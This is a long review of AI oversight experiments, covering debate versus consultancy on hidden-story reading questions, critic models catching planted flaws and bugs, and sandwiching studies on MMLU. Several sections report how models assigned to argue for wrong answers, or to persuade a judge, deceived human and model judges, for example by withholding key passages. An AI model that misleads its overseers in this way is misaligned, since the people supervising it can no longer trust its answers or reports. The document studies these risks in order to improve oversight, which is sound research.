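Judges who got a consultancy wrong usually lacked the evidence they needed. In 52% of these cases, a dishonest consultant had withheld key passages. In a debate, an opponent can supply such passages but has to find them first. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had left out important evidence. In 25%, some of them the same debates, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. The penalty for extra rounds may have encouraged judges to stop early.

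Debate's advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right in 78% of GPT-4's debates and 80% of its consultancies, a difference well within chance. GPT-4 used only 127 of the 500 characters allowed for new quotations in each round of debate, compared with 362 for the human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted was repetition. Consultancy with GPT-4 looked safe mainly because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. They were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Human consultants defending the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

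Judges did worse under the logarithmic scoring rule than their accuracies suggest. Human debate averaged $-0.89$, while the other three conditions averaged between $-1.16$ and $-1.24$. In those three conditions, judges would have scored better by answering 50% at the start and stopping there. Human consultancies lasted four rounds on average, so the penalty for length explains only about 0.2 points of their loss. Overconfidence in wrong answers explains much of the rest.

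### Models as debaters

Khan and colleagues improved the debates by having GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each speech. A second copy of the model, which could not see the story, picked the most persuasive version. Debates lasted three rounds. Debaters were limited to 150 words per speech and consultants to 300, so that debate and consultancy transcripts had the same maximum length. A program compared every quotation with the story and marked it as verified or unverified.

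Human judges were right 78% of the time after consultancy and 88% after debate. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, accuracy was 54% after consultancy and 76% after debate. The same model scored 92.5% when it could read the story, and debate recovered about 62% of the gap. As selection made the models more persuasive, judges became more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy, where more persuasive advisers were also better at deceiving them.

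Khan and colleagues measured unaided human accuracy, which was 60%, on 24 questions. They measured debate and consultancy on a different set of 47, because a person who has judged a story once already knows something about it. If one set was harder than the other, the 28-point gain over the unaided baseline could overstate or understate the benefit of debate. The comparison between debate and consultancy doesn't have this problem, because both used the same 47 questions.

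Several of their tests help explain where the benefit comes from. Human judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than those who only read a finished transcript. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and further rounds did not help. The model judge did better when debaters could only quote the story than when they could also argue, and it did worst when they could argue but not quote. Without verified quotations, a dishonest debater can invent a different plot. But no quotation can prove that a story never mentions bounty hunters, and in 26% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate by quoting.

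These models had not been trained to debate. Radhakrishnan had earlier trained versions of Claude 2 to debate at Anthropic, with each side making one speech without seeing the other's. The judge trained alongside the debaters, and its accuracy on questions held back from training rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. But more skilled debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate, so much of the improvement may have come from training the judge.

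In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found the link between debater skill and judge accuracy that Radhakrishnan had looked for. They trained a small model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, to win two-turn debates against copies of itself. The reward was the confidence of a fixed judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had tuned on human verdicts from earlier experiments. Although this reward did not depend on which answer was correct, the judge's accuracy on 433 test questions rose by 4 points as the debaters improved. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge produced no such gain.

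Arnesen and colleagues also split the advantage of debate into steps by adding two stronger versions of consultancy. Their accuracies, averaged over several stages of training, were:

| What the judge receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, who argues for the wrong answer half the time | 68% |
| One consultant for each answer, judged separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| One consultant for each answer, judged side by side | 75% |
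| A debate in which each side can answer the other | 77% |

Hearing a case for both answers accounted for seven points of the nine-point gap between a single consultant and a debate. Rebuttal could account for only the other two, which may instead reflect the debaters' training, since the consultants had never faced an opponent. Debates with one speech per side, which had no rebuttal, were as useful to the judge as debates with two. Trained debaters also quoted almost twice as many words from the story as they had before training, while trained consultants quoted 70% fewer.

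Researchers were still hiding QuALITY passages from judges in 2025. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, for example, the debaters read the passage and the judge sees only the debate transcript.

### Why the results changed

The table sets the two null results beside the first positive one.

| | Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Michael and colleagues |
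|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the story | All of it, for 90 seconds | All of it, for five minutes per judgment | Only the debaters' quotations |
| Length of debate | One argument per side | One argument and one rebuttal per side | Until the judge stops, 2.7 rounds on average |
| Questions from the judge | No | No | Yes |
| Judges | Crowdworkers | Freelancers selected in a pilot | Mostly competitive debaters |
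| Comparison condition | Snippets for both answers, no arguments | Snippets for both answers, no arguments | One adviser, wrong half the time |
| Result | Arguments did not help | Arguments did not help | Debate 84%, consultancy 74% |

Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons for their better result: longer debates, questions from the judge and a larger gap between judge and debaters. Later experiments give little support to the first two. Khan and colleagues found no benefit from extra rounds or from letting human judges ask questions, and Arnesen and colleagues found one speech per side as good as two. But those debates were between models, which may be worse than trained human debaters at using a second round or answering a question.

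That makes the hidden story the most likely of the three. A judge who can't open the text has to get everything from the debaters, whom the judge could otherwise ignore. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) offers a similar explanation, that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Other experiments have found a smaller advantage for debate when judges can see everything.

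Hiding the story amounts to a time limit of zero seconds, at which judges are right about half the time. With 60 seconds, they did about as well as with 120. Most of the effect of access must therefore occur below a minute. Parrish and colleagues had no data in that range, so their tests of different time limits don't settle how reading time affects judges' accuracy.

Even with a clean comparison of time limits, the studies would still differ in the questions they asked, which is the last difference in the table. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments help a judge who already has evidence for both sides, while Michael and colleagues asked whether two opposing advisers are better than one. The first answer can be no and the second yes without contradiction. In the one-turn study, snippets and arguments together did beat the story alone, by 1 to 5 points. With the story hidden, Khan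 and colleagues found that a model judge did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments, the same pattern Parrish and colleagues had found in people.

Together, the experiments give good evidence that judges benefit from seeing the best passages for each answer, but much weaker evidence that they benefit from the arguing itself. This matters for oversight beyond reading tests, because many hard questions have no source text for a debater to quote.

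To isolate the effect of hiding the story, an experimenter would have to hold the questions, arguments and judges constant and randomly assign each judge either 90 seconds with the text or none. None of these studies did that. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) applies the same principle to rebuttal. In one condition, the judge sees the proposed answer and a critic's opening statement but none of the later exchange. The proposed answer is the same as in the full debate, so a difference in accuracy can be attributed to what the debaters said afterward.

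## Planting flaws in summaries and other answers

Unlike multiple-choice questions, most of what people ask chatbots to write has no answer key. Two good summaries of the same article can differ in almost every sentence, so an experimenter can't score a summary by comparing it with a single correct one. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI faced this problem in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), which tests whether a model can help people find flaws in summaries.

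Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as what a story reveals about a character's disappearance. The team trained a language model to write critiques, short comments that each point out one flaw. Labelers, who were hourly contractors, reported about 50% more flaws in the summaries when they had the model's critiques than when they didn't.

That increase is hard to interpret, because the count goes up whether the model's critique showed the labeler a real flaw or persuaded them of a false claim. Saunders and colleagues had first asked labelers to compare answers, treating the combined judgment of five people as the ground truth. They dropped that method because it needed much more labeling and model-written critiques produced only small improvements, within the noise.

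### Clearly wrong but slow to catch

Saunders and colleagues had labelers write two summaries for the same question, one honest and one misleading. The misleading summary had to be clearly wrong, but in a way that would take readers a long time to notice. The researchers asked for severe flaws of different kinds. Some contradicted a part of the text that was hard to find, or something the text only implied. Others left out an important detail that readers could easily overlook. The labeler also recorded the intended critique, a statement of what was wrong with the summary. There was usually only one, since a summary with many flaws would be easy to catch.

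One honest summary described the duties of two government bodies in Azerbaijan. It mentioned that the Ministry of Internal Affairs prevents criminal offenses "by the police service and ministry staff". In the misleading version, the writer replaced the police service with "the judges". The intended critique was that the passage gives the ministry no jurisdiction over judges. A labeler working alone missed the error, listed two omissions and rated the summary 5 out of 7. Another labeler, who had the model's critiques, selected one that pointed out the false claim about judges.

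This summary probably had a second, unplanned error. Both versions said the Prosecutor's Office protects ordinary citizens, but a labeler who reviewed the honest version could not find that duty in the article. The writer's record therefore guarantees at least one flaw in the summary, but there may be more.

Omissions can be even harder to spot because no sentence in the summary is false. For a question about the Isle of Man Treasury, the writer deleted a closing sentence about the Treasury's almost 50 responsibilities. The intended critique was that the answer listed only a minority of them. Neither labeler noticed, and the one with help chose a critique about something else.

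Some planted flaws were much easier to catch. In two of the ten examples printed in the paper, the misleading summary was just "No answer", although the text covered the topic. Labelers caught both with or without help.

### From 27% to 45%

In the main experiment, each question had an honest summary, a misleading one and one written by the model that wrote the critiques. Six labelers who had not seen the text before worked on each question. Each reviewed one of the three summaries, either without critiques or with eight from the model, from which the software had removed duplicates.

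The passages were 2,048 to 3,840 tokens long, or very roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words. Saunders and colleagues chose longer passages than they had used in training because they wanted the critiques to have a larger effect. Labelers could read the whole passage and had no time limit. Their instructions were to read only as much as they needed, but to take long enough to find every possible critique at least 90% of the time.

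The writer of each misleading summary then checked whether the labelers had found the intended flaw. Labelers working alone found it 27±5% of the time, and those with help found it 45±5% of the time. The margins are one standard error, so the 18-point difference is about 2.5 times its standard error and is unlikely to be due to chance. The writers also judged 73% of the critiques from labelers working alone to be valid, and 71% of those from labelers with help.

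These figures are stronger evidence than the number of critiques. A labeler can raise that number by accepting false or trivial complaints, but gets credit for a planted flaw only by finding something the writer already knew was wrong. The share of valid critiques helps show whether labelers found more planted flaws just by accepting everything the model suggested, since doing that would probably lower the share.

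Labelers with help still accepted more false critiques in total, because they submitted more critiques of every kind. Valid critiques per misleading summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. Together with the shares above, this implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to about 0.39.

If every planted flaw was real, the highest possible score is 100%. Labelers working alone fell 73 points short of that, and the critiques recovered only 18 of those points, or about a quarter.

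The scoring also depended on the writers' judgment. One misleading summary was just the claim that earthquakes can't be predicted. The intended critique was that the summary should have explained the difficulties of prediction in detail, but a labeler working alone objected that the claim was false. It is debatable whether that labeler found the intended flaw.

Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that they had no robust ground truth for the rest of their data. Labelers working alone found at least one flaw in the model's own summaries 54% of the time, compared with 78% of the time with help, but nobody knows how many of those summaries were flawed. When labelers compared two critiques, they agreed on the better one only about 75% of the time. The results for planted flaws make it more plausible that many of the extra flaws labelers found with help were real, but they don't prove it.

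The authors also warn that the task left little room for help to make a difference because it was not very hard for people, who needed at most about ten minutes. Labelers working alone missed 73% of the planted flaws, but many of those flaws would probably have been obvious to someone who compared every sentence of the summary with the passage. The critiques may mainly have made up for incomplete reading. If so, the result is weaker evidence about tasks that people cannot do even when they read everything.

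### Tasks that a program can check

Saunders and colleagues added four synthetic tasks to get a ground truth that didn't depend on anyone's judgment. For each task, they wrote a program that could check whether an answer was right and whether a critique of it was valid.

| Task | A valid critique must name |
|---|---|
| Add two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value |
| Sort a list of words alphabetically | A missing or extra word, or two neighboring words in the wrong order |
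| 3-SAT, a logic puzzle | A condition that the answer fails to satisfy |
| Answer several questions about a passage | A question with a wrong answer, and the right answer to it |

Suppose a model adds 505,579 and 900,050 and gets 1,505,629. The correct sum is 1,405,629, so a valid critique is that the sixth digit from the right should be 4.

In 3-SAT, the model has to set a list of variables to true or false so that every condition in a formula holds. One condition in the paper's example is

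$$\neg g \lor f \lor a$$

The condition holds if $g$ is false, $f$ is true or $a$ is true. The model's answer made $g$ true and both $f$ and $a$ false, so the condition fails. A judge can confirm this critique by checking only that condition, but must check every condition to confirm that an answer is correct. Saunders and colleagues chose tasks with this property because critiques are most useful when they are easier to evaluate than the original problem.

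The program can calculate the correct result for addition, sorting and 3-SAT. It is less reliable for the reading questions because it uses the answer key of RACE, the exam dataset in which some questions have no unique correct answer.

The researchers used these tasks to study whether a model can recognize a wrong answer without being able to explain what is wrong with it. They generated two answers to a problem and chose between them in two ways. One used the model's own estimate of whether each answer contained a flaw, and the other used the critiques it wrote, counting only those the program accepted as valid. The model's estimates led to better choices on 3-SAT, and also on the summaries, where people judged the critiques. This suggests that the model had some knowledge it didn't put into its critiques. The critiques led to better choices on addition and the reading questions, but they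 had an unfair advantage because the program had already thrown out the invalid ones.

No person had to judge anything in these tasks, so they measure exactly how well a model writes critiques, but not whether a human judge could use those critiques.

### Bugs inserted into code

Saunders and colleagues suggested moving to harder tasks with a more objective ground truth, such as programming. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), also at OpenAI, did this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to review code written by ChatGPT. Much of its training data came from what they called tampering, in which contractors inserted subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had just caught it in a code review.

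They also had to test each bug on an AI critic and confirm that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. If the critic catches a bug with probability $q$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that the bug passes this test is

$$1-q^3$$

The filter is fairly weak, since a bug that the critic catches 80% of the time still passes 49% of the time, and McAleese and colleagues didn't strictly enforce it. Even so, the bugs became noticeably subtler. The researchers also trained other models to tell altered code from the original, to check whether the editing had left obvious traces. Small models had difficulty with this.

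During training, the person who had inserted a bug also compared the critiques of that code and, as OpenAI explains in its summary of the work, could easily tell whether a critique had caught the bug. In the evaluation, raters saw a description of the bug. They agreed with each other more often about whether a critique mentioned that bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained trivial complaints. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics without any tampered code, the critics performed much worse, possibly because the ratings they learned from were less consistent.

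Human reviewers caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than either CriticGPT or ordinary ChatGPT. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and took about 50 minutes per answer. McAleese and colleagues thought the reviewers caught fewer bugs mainly because they made fewer comments. The reviewers also did not know some of the software libraries, and some of the bugs were hard to find.

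Raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one in more than 80% of comparisons on inserted bugs, but in 63% on naturally occurring ones. McAleese and colleagues collected the natural bugs from unaltered ChatGPT answers in which a labeler had already noticed a clear problem.

Part of the difference may come from how the natural bugs were selected. Suppose half of a model's bugs are obvious, and a reviewer has an 80% chance of catching each of them. The other half are subtle, with a 20% chance. A reviewer would catch 50% of all the bugs. But 80% of the bugs that one reviewer catches are obvious, so a second reviewer looking only at those bugs would catch

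$$0.8(0.8)+0.2(0.2)=0.68$$

The reviewers seem 18 points better than they are because the collection leaves out bugs that nobody noticed. Inserted bugs avoid this problem, since the experimenter knows about them even if every reviewer misses them. But McAleese and colleagues found that the inserted bugs were more severe on average and quite different from the errors models make on their own. As a result, one version of CriticGPT learned to stop mentioning many types of error that were rarer among the inserted bugs.

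They also tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a labeler had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic claimed to have found a problem, reviewers who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second labeler gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged. There was also no ground truth, so some reviewers may have believed a false critique. Saunders and colleagues had used planted flaws to address this problem.

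Competition programming provides natural errors that can be identified objectively, because each problem comes with tests that a correct program must pass. McAleese and colleagues sampled many ChatGPT solutions to hard problems and, for each problem, paired one that passed with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct program without running either one. Critiques gave them no statistically significant benefit.

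This null result is a reason not to assume that a method that finds planted bugs will help people judge a model's own mistakes. It doesn't show that the critic's success depended on the bugs being planted, because these problems were also much harder. The team had to sample many solutions to get a correct one, but provided only one critique per solution, from an early version of the critic.

### Experts mark the errors

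A planted flaw has a known location, but many oversight experiments record only whether the judge reached the right verdict. They therefore miss cases where a judge rejects a flawed solution because of an error that isn't there. To make such cases detectable, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) built *FindTheFlaws*, five datasets of long solutions in which experts described or located the errors. Some of the errors were planted, and models made the others on their own.

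| Dataset | Source of the flawed text | Who or what confirmed the flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA (mathematics, science and finance) | GPT-4 put errors into correct solutions | The research team |
| GPQA Diamond Plus (graduate-level science) | GPT-4 drafted deceptive solutions, most of which experts revised | Subject experts, most with PhDs |
| Python650 (programming) | GPT-4 put bugs into correct programs, and also argued for and against each program | Test cases for the programs, programmers for the arguments |
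| Adversarial MedQA (medicine) | GPT-4 answered exam questions, mostly ones it got wrong | Two clinicians per question |
| CELS (law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban) | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argued for each of two answers | Two or three experts per sentence |

For the science questions, Recchia and colleagues asked the experts for errors that could fool a non-expert with time to search the internet and use a calculator. They also wanted other experts to be able to agree on the first wrong step. The experts modified 165 of the drafts and accepted 33 unchanged.

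Even when an error was planted, its location was sometimes disputable. Recchia and colleagues gave OpenAI's model o3 both the correct solution and the flawed one, labeled as such, and asked it to describe the first error. Its description matched the experts' in 78.5% of cases. Some mismatches may be mistakes by o3 or by the model that compared the descriptions, but some probably reflect real ambiguity, since one wrong assumption can affect several steps and people may disagree about where the reasoning first goes wrong.

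Agreement was harder to reach on errors that nobody had planted. In the surgery arguments, at least one reviewer objected to 1,077 of 2,383 sentences, but both objected to only 598. Recchia and colleagues labeled the other 479 ambiguous and excluded them from their tests. In the medical dataset, clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each question, and for 97 of 319 questions neither clinician chose the official answer. The researchers excluded these questions too. Both exclusions make the ground truth more reliable but probably remove many of the errors that are hardest to judge.

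Expecting errors may also change how people judge. One clinician reviewed all 319 medical answers and learned partway through that the model did poorly on these questions. After that, the clinician agreed with the answer key 57.6% of the time, up from 45.6%. The other clinicians, who shared the second review, showed no such change, and practice could explain some of the first clinician's improvement. Still, judges in any test with planted flaws may look harder than usual if they know most of the answers are wrong.

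Across the datasets, judging whether a solution was flawed and naming the flaw were different abilities. GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling correct science solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the error. The hardest test used arguments that reached the right verdict about a program through faulty reasoning. The best model identified the fault 40.1% of the time, and human programmers did so 26.4% of the time. Such arguments were common. Annotators found problems in 323 of the 648 arguments GPT-4 made for correct verdicts.

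### When planted errors are too easy to catch

Planting errors lets an experimenter change one thing at a time. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) compares several ways of laying out a model's reasoning. Natural errors would vary from one layout to another, so the researchers planted errors in solutions that were correct in every layout. They checked by hand that each altered solution contained exactly one intended error.

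A test with only flawed answers would reward a judge who objects to everything. The benchmark in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) therefore includes an unaltered copy of each scientific paper, on which any reported error counts as a false alarm. Three other copies contain four planted errors each, so that no single copy has an unrealistic number. The unaltered copies are an imperfect control because published papers contain real mistakes, and an AI reviewer could be penalized for correctly reporting one.

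Planted errors can also make a method look better than it is. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tests a system that answers questions by querying a database and withholds answers that look unreliable. The researchers planted 480 errors of eight kinds in correct answers. Rule-based checks caught every planted error of the kinds they covered, and checks by a language model led the system to withhold 70% to 90% of the others. But the system withheld only 43.7% of the answers that were wrong without a planted error. It also withheld between a third and two fifths of the unaltered correct answers, so it could barely tell real errors from correct answers.

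The planted errors were of the kinds the checks were designed to find, while real mistakes could be of any kind. Planting the kinds of errors that a model really makes should reduce this problem, but may not be enough. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), the mistakes planted in multiplication problems covered nearly all of those the model made by itself, but training on them still failed to teach the model to correct its own mistakes.

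## Exam questions outside the judge's expertise: MMLU and the first sandwiching experiment

A model answering exam questions can make its own mistakes. The experimenter can find them with the answer key, but a judge who never studied the subject cannot easily find them.

A widely used source of these questions is MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). Students gathered its 15,908 multiple-choice questions from free online sources, such as practice tests for the US medical licensing exam. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. One describes a man with abnormal blood results after thyroid surgery and asks which damaged blood vessel is responsible. A layperson with unlimited time could still have to guess among options like "branch of the thyrocervical trunk", which makes this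 a skill gap. Because the dataset includes the correct answer, the experiment doesn't need a doctor.

### Questioning an unreliable assistant

In November 2022, Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic used MMLU and QuALITY for the first sandwiching experiment. They hired a separate group of five people for each task through Surge AI, a data-labeling company. Participants earned at least $20 an hour, with no bonus for correct answers. Each person answered 100 questions with an AI assistant's help and then a different 100 alone. When working alone, they could not search the web, where many of MMLU's questions and answers were available.

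The assistant was a language model with 52 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and Anthropic had trained it to be helpful in conversation. For MMLU, participants had no time limit and decided for themselves what to tell the assistant. For QuALITY, the assistant received the whole story, and participants had five minutes to question it, look through the text and choose an answer. The assistant tended to stick to its earlier mistakes, so participants could press a button to clear the conversation and start over.

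One MMLU question concerns a deed that limits future building on some farmland to single-family homes on lots of at least two acres. The participant had to decide whether this was an easement, an affirmative covenant, a negative covenant or a covenant for quiet enjoyment. They asked the assistant to define the three covenants, then asked which one fitted a restriction on lot size. The assistant correctly chose the negative covenant, a promise not to do something.

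Bowman and colleagues also tested the assistant without a human partner. It did best when it wrote out 20 lines of reasoning for each question and gave the answer from the one that a scoring model rated highest. On MMLU, this method was right 65.6% of the time. Participants were right 57.2% of the time alone and 75.4% with the assistant, and expert accuracy was estimated at 90%. On QuALITY, the assistant's best result was 66.9%. Participants scored 48.6% alone and 76.8% with the assistant, compared with 93.5% for people who had unlimited time to read.

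The shares of the difficulty gap recovered on MMLU and QuALITY were therefore

$$\frac{75.4-57.2}{90-57.2}\approx0.55 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{76.8-48.6}{93.5-48.6}\approx0.63$$

Participants saw different questions with and without help, so one set may have been easier. Even if all four participants whose results counted had found the same questions difficult, the 18-point gain on MMLU would be about 2.8 times its standard error. The ten-point lead over the assistant's best setting is less certain, at about 2.2 times its standard error on the same assumption.

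### How a model no better than the judge could help

When the assistant answered MMLU questions without writing out its reasoning, it got 57.2% right, the same as the unaided participants. It was more accurate than they were only in its better settings, and then only slightly, a small lead for a sandwiching experiment.

Two partners with equal scores can still help each other if they know different things. Suppose a participant knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses among the four options on the rest. To be right 57.2% of the time, they must know about 43% of the answers:

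$$k+0.25(1-k)=0.572 \quad\Rightarrow\quad k\approx0.43$$

If this participant accepts the model's answer whenever they don't know their own, and the model is right on 57.2% of those questions, their accuracy becomes

$$0.43+0.57(0.572)\approx0.756$$

That is almost exactly the 75.4% that participants achieved. The close match is partly luck, because questions that people can't answer are probably harder for the model too. But it shows that participants could have gained 18 points just by recognizing when they knew the answer themselves, without judging whether the model was right. This strategy no longer helps once the model can correctly answer every question the judge can.

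Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the original data in *Confirmation bias* and found signs of the strategy. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In data from a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. People probably asked more about questions they found difficult, so long conversations did not necessarily cause the mistakes. Still, one would expect this pattern if participants often knew the answer already. On QuALITY, they sent an average of 4.5 messages in both cases, so the gain there probably has another explanation.

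Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which prior knowledge would be less useful. They gave 192 people two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. For each person, they chose four questions of which GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three correctly. They also taught participants the questioning strategies that had seemed to work in the earlier experiment. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after participants talked to the model, but anyone who had accepted all of the model's original answers would have scored 75%.

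Assuming experts would answer every question correctly, these participants recovered 36% of the gap, while accepting every answer from the model would have recovered 44%. The share recovered can therefore make an oversight method look useful when it is worse than accepting the model's answers unchecked. To rule this out, researchers also have to report the model's accuracy on its own, as Bowman and colleagues did.

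More time and web access did not solve the problem. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues asked 106 freelancers to spend about 20 minutes researching each question after seeing GPT-4's answer. The freelancers were right 74% of the time, or 73% if they also had a GPT-4-written list of points to check. GPT-4 alone was right 75% of the time. After their research, the freelancers were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

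*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) found a similar pattern on MMLU itself. On mathematics questions, people who talked to GPT-4o did better than people working alone but worse than GPT-4o alone. People who talked to Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, did about as well as it did alone. They sometimes caught its errors, which made up for the information they left out of their questions. In pilot tests, most people found the college mathematics questions so difficult that they tended to accept the model's first answer.

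Participants beat the model in the 2022 experiment, when its knowledge was about equal to theirs, but not in these later studies, when its knowledge was much greater. Future supervisors will also have much less knowledge than their models, so the 2022 result is weak evidence that talking to a model will be enough to oversee it.

### Useful strategies and confident mistakes

Participants in the 2022 experiment learned to trust the assistant on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Many asked for definitions and background before asking for an answer, so that a plausible wrong answer would not influence them early. Participants also presented each option as a separate true-or-false question, restarting the conversation each time, and looked for contradictions. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and searched the story to check that they were real. The assistant was less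 useful for questions of interpretation, where it tended to invent details or rely on weak evidence.

The true-or-false tactic failed on a question about which leadership style led to the most work in a 1939 experiment. The correct answer is authoritarian. In one conversation, the assistant claimed that democratic leadership had produced the most work and laissez-faire leadership the least. In another, it claimed that authoritarian leadership was the least effective. The assistant contradicted itself about which style came last, but it rejected the correct answer both times, and the participant chose democratic.

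The assistant's help raised participants' average confidence on MMLU from 54% to 80%. They had been slightly underconfident without it, but with it they were overconfident, since only 75.4% of their answers were right. On QuALITY, confidence rose from 38% to 75%, close to the accuracy of 76.8%. Being able to check quotations may have helped participants judge how far to trust the assistant on QuALITY, whereas on MMLU they had no text to check its claims against.

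Bowman and colleagues also combined the four participants' answers to each question, giving more weight to confident ones. With the assistant's help, the combined answers were right 78% of the time on MMLU. Confidence in the combined answer was the maximum possible on 84 of the 100 questions, but 19% of those answers were wrong, which accounts for about 16 of the group's 22 mistakes. The method for combining answers treats agreement between participants as independent evidence, but all four had questioned the same assistant and could have believed the same false claim.

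Combining answers helped much more on QuALITY, where assisted accuracy rose from 76.8% for individuals to 86.0% for the group. The 93.5% ceiling also comes from a panel's majority answer, so it is fairer to compare it with the group's accuracy than with individuals'. Assistance closed 83% of the gap between the group's unaided accuracy of 50.0% and the ceiling.

### Removing the best participants

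In each of the two groups, one person did better alone than the assistant at its best. The first answered 84% of the MMLU questions correctly, and the second answered 89% of the QuALITY questions correctly. Bowman and colleagues left both out of the results, so the averages cover only four people per task. They could not fully rule out cheating but thought the first was unusually good at trivia and the second at speed-reading. Finishing a typical 5,000-word story in five minutes requires reading 1,000 words a minute.

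People who don't need the model are unsuitable for sandwiching, but removing them makes it harder to see cases where assistance doesn't help. If the two people who were removed had been included and had done no better with the assistant, the average gain would have been 14.6 points on MMLU instead of 18.2, and 22.6 points on QuALITY instead of 28.2. The share of the gap recovered would have barely changed, at 53% on MMLU and 61% on QuALITY, because the gaps would have been smaller too. The removals therefore don't explain the main result, unless the assistant misled these two people.

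Unaided participants answered 48.6% of QuALITY questions correctly in five minutes, hardly more than the 48.2% that Pang and colleagues measured with a 45-second limit. Removing the fastest reader may help explain why the gap is so small, since including that reader would have raised the average to 56.7%. Pang and colleagues also paid a bonus for each correct answer, which may have encouraged their participants to search harder.

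On MMLU, too, unaided accuracy varies widely with who takes the test. Hendrycks and colleagues found that crowdworkers were right 34.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), which also used MMLU questions, lists an average human accuracy of 50%. With a ceiling of 90%, the difficulty gap is more than 55 points for the crowdworkers but 6 points for the participant who scored 84%.

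### Showing participants the answers

Bowman and colleagues had the software show participants the correct answer after each question, so that participants could learn which strategies worked and try new ones. By question 50, a participant had seen the assistant succeed and fail dozens of times and had a good idea of when to trust it, but real supervisors don't get this feedback.

The feedback doesn't seem to have improved accuracy much. Five of the eight participants did better in the second half of the assisted questions than in the first, and the average improvement was only 0.7%. But with 50 questions in each half, the comparison could easily miss an improvement of a few points, and it would also miss anything participants learned from the first few questions. Because everyone answered the assisted questions first, practice would mainly have raised their later unaided scores, making the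 assistant look less useful than it was.

Bowman and colleagues also simplified the original proposal by letting participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and by replacing the experts with an answer key. A key makes scoring easy and consistent, but it can't show whether a participant reached the right answer for a good reason, or how well experts would do with the same assistant. The format may also have made the task easier for the model, since multiple-choice questions are common on the web and therefore in training data. People supervising a more capable system will often need help with work that looks much less like the model's training.

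### An estimated ceiling and a flawed key

The 90% ceiling for MMLU is an estimate by Hendrycks and colleagues, who put it at 89.8%. They based it on the scores of real exam-takers at the 95th percentile, such as about 87% on the medical licensing exam, and made "an educated guess" where they had no such figure. The estimate describes a hypothetical group with a strong candidate for every subject, since one person is unlikely to do that well in both virology and contract law. Participants recovered 55% of the gap with the ceiling set at 90%, but would have recovered 65% if the true ceiling were 85%, or 48% if it were 95%.

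Errors in the answer key lower the ceiling further. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 6.49% of all MMLU questions have some flaw, based on a review by 14 experts of 100 questions from each subject. Some questions refer to missing material, such as an "equation 16" that isn't included. One logic question counts only one of two equivalent formulas as correct.

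The table estimates how many points someone with perfect knowledge of every subject would lose because of these flaws. The shares of questions come from Gema and colleagues, but the chances of matching the answer key are rough assumptions.

| Flaw | Share of questions | Chance of matching the key | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key marks the wrong option | 1.42% | None | 1.4 |
| More than one option is correct | 1.54% | 50% | 0.8 |
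| No option is correct | 0.62% | 25% | 0.5 |
| The question or its options are unclear | 2.91% | 25% to 100% | 0 to 2.2 |

Even a perfect expert would therefore score only about 95% to 97%. An expert who got 90% of the sound questions right would score about 86% to 88% on the whole set. If that were the ceiling, participants in the 2022 experiment would have recovered 60% to 64% of the gap. This correction is approximate because Gema and colleagues reviewed the test set, while Bowman and colleagues drew their questions from the smaller validation set.

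The flaws also vary widely by subject. The reviewers found problems in 57 of the 100 virology questions, 25 of the college chemistry questions and 18 of the professional law questions, but none in nine other subjects. Many of the law questions leave out which jurisdiction's law applies, and 11 of the 100 had more than one correct option. Law otherwise seems a good choice for an oversight experiment because most people can't check the answers.

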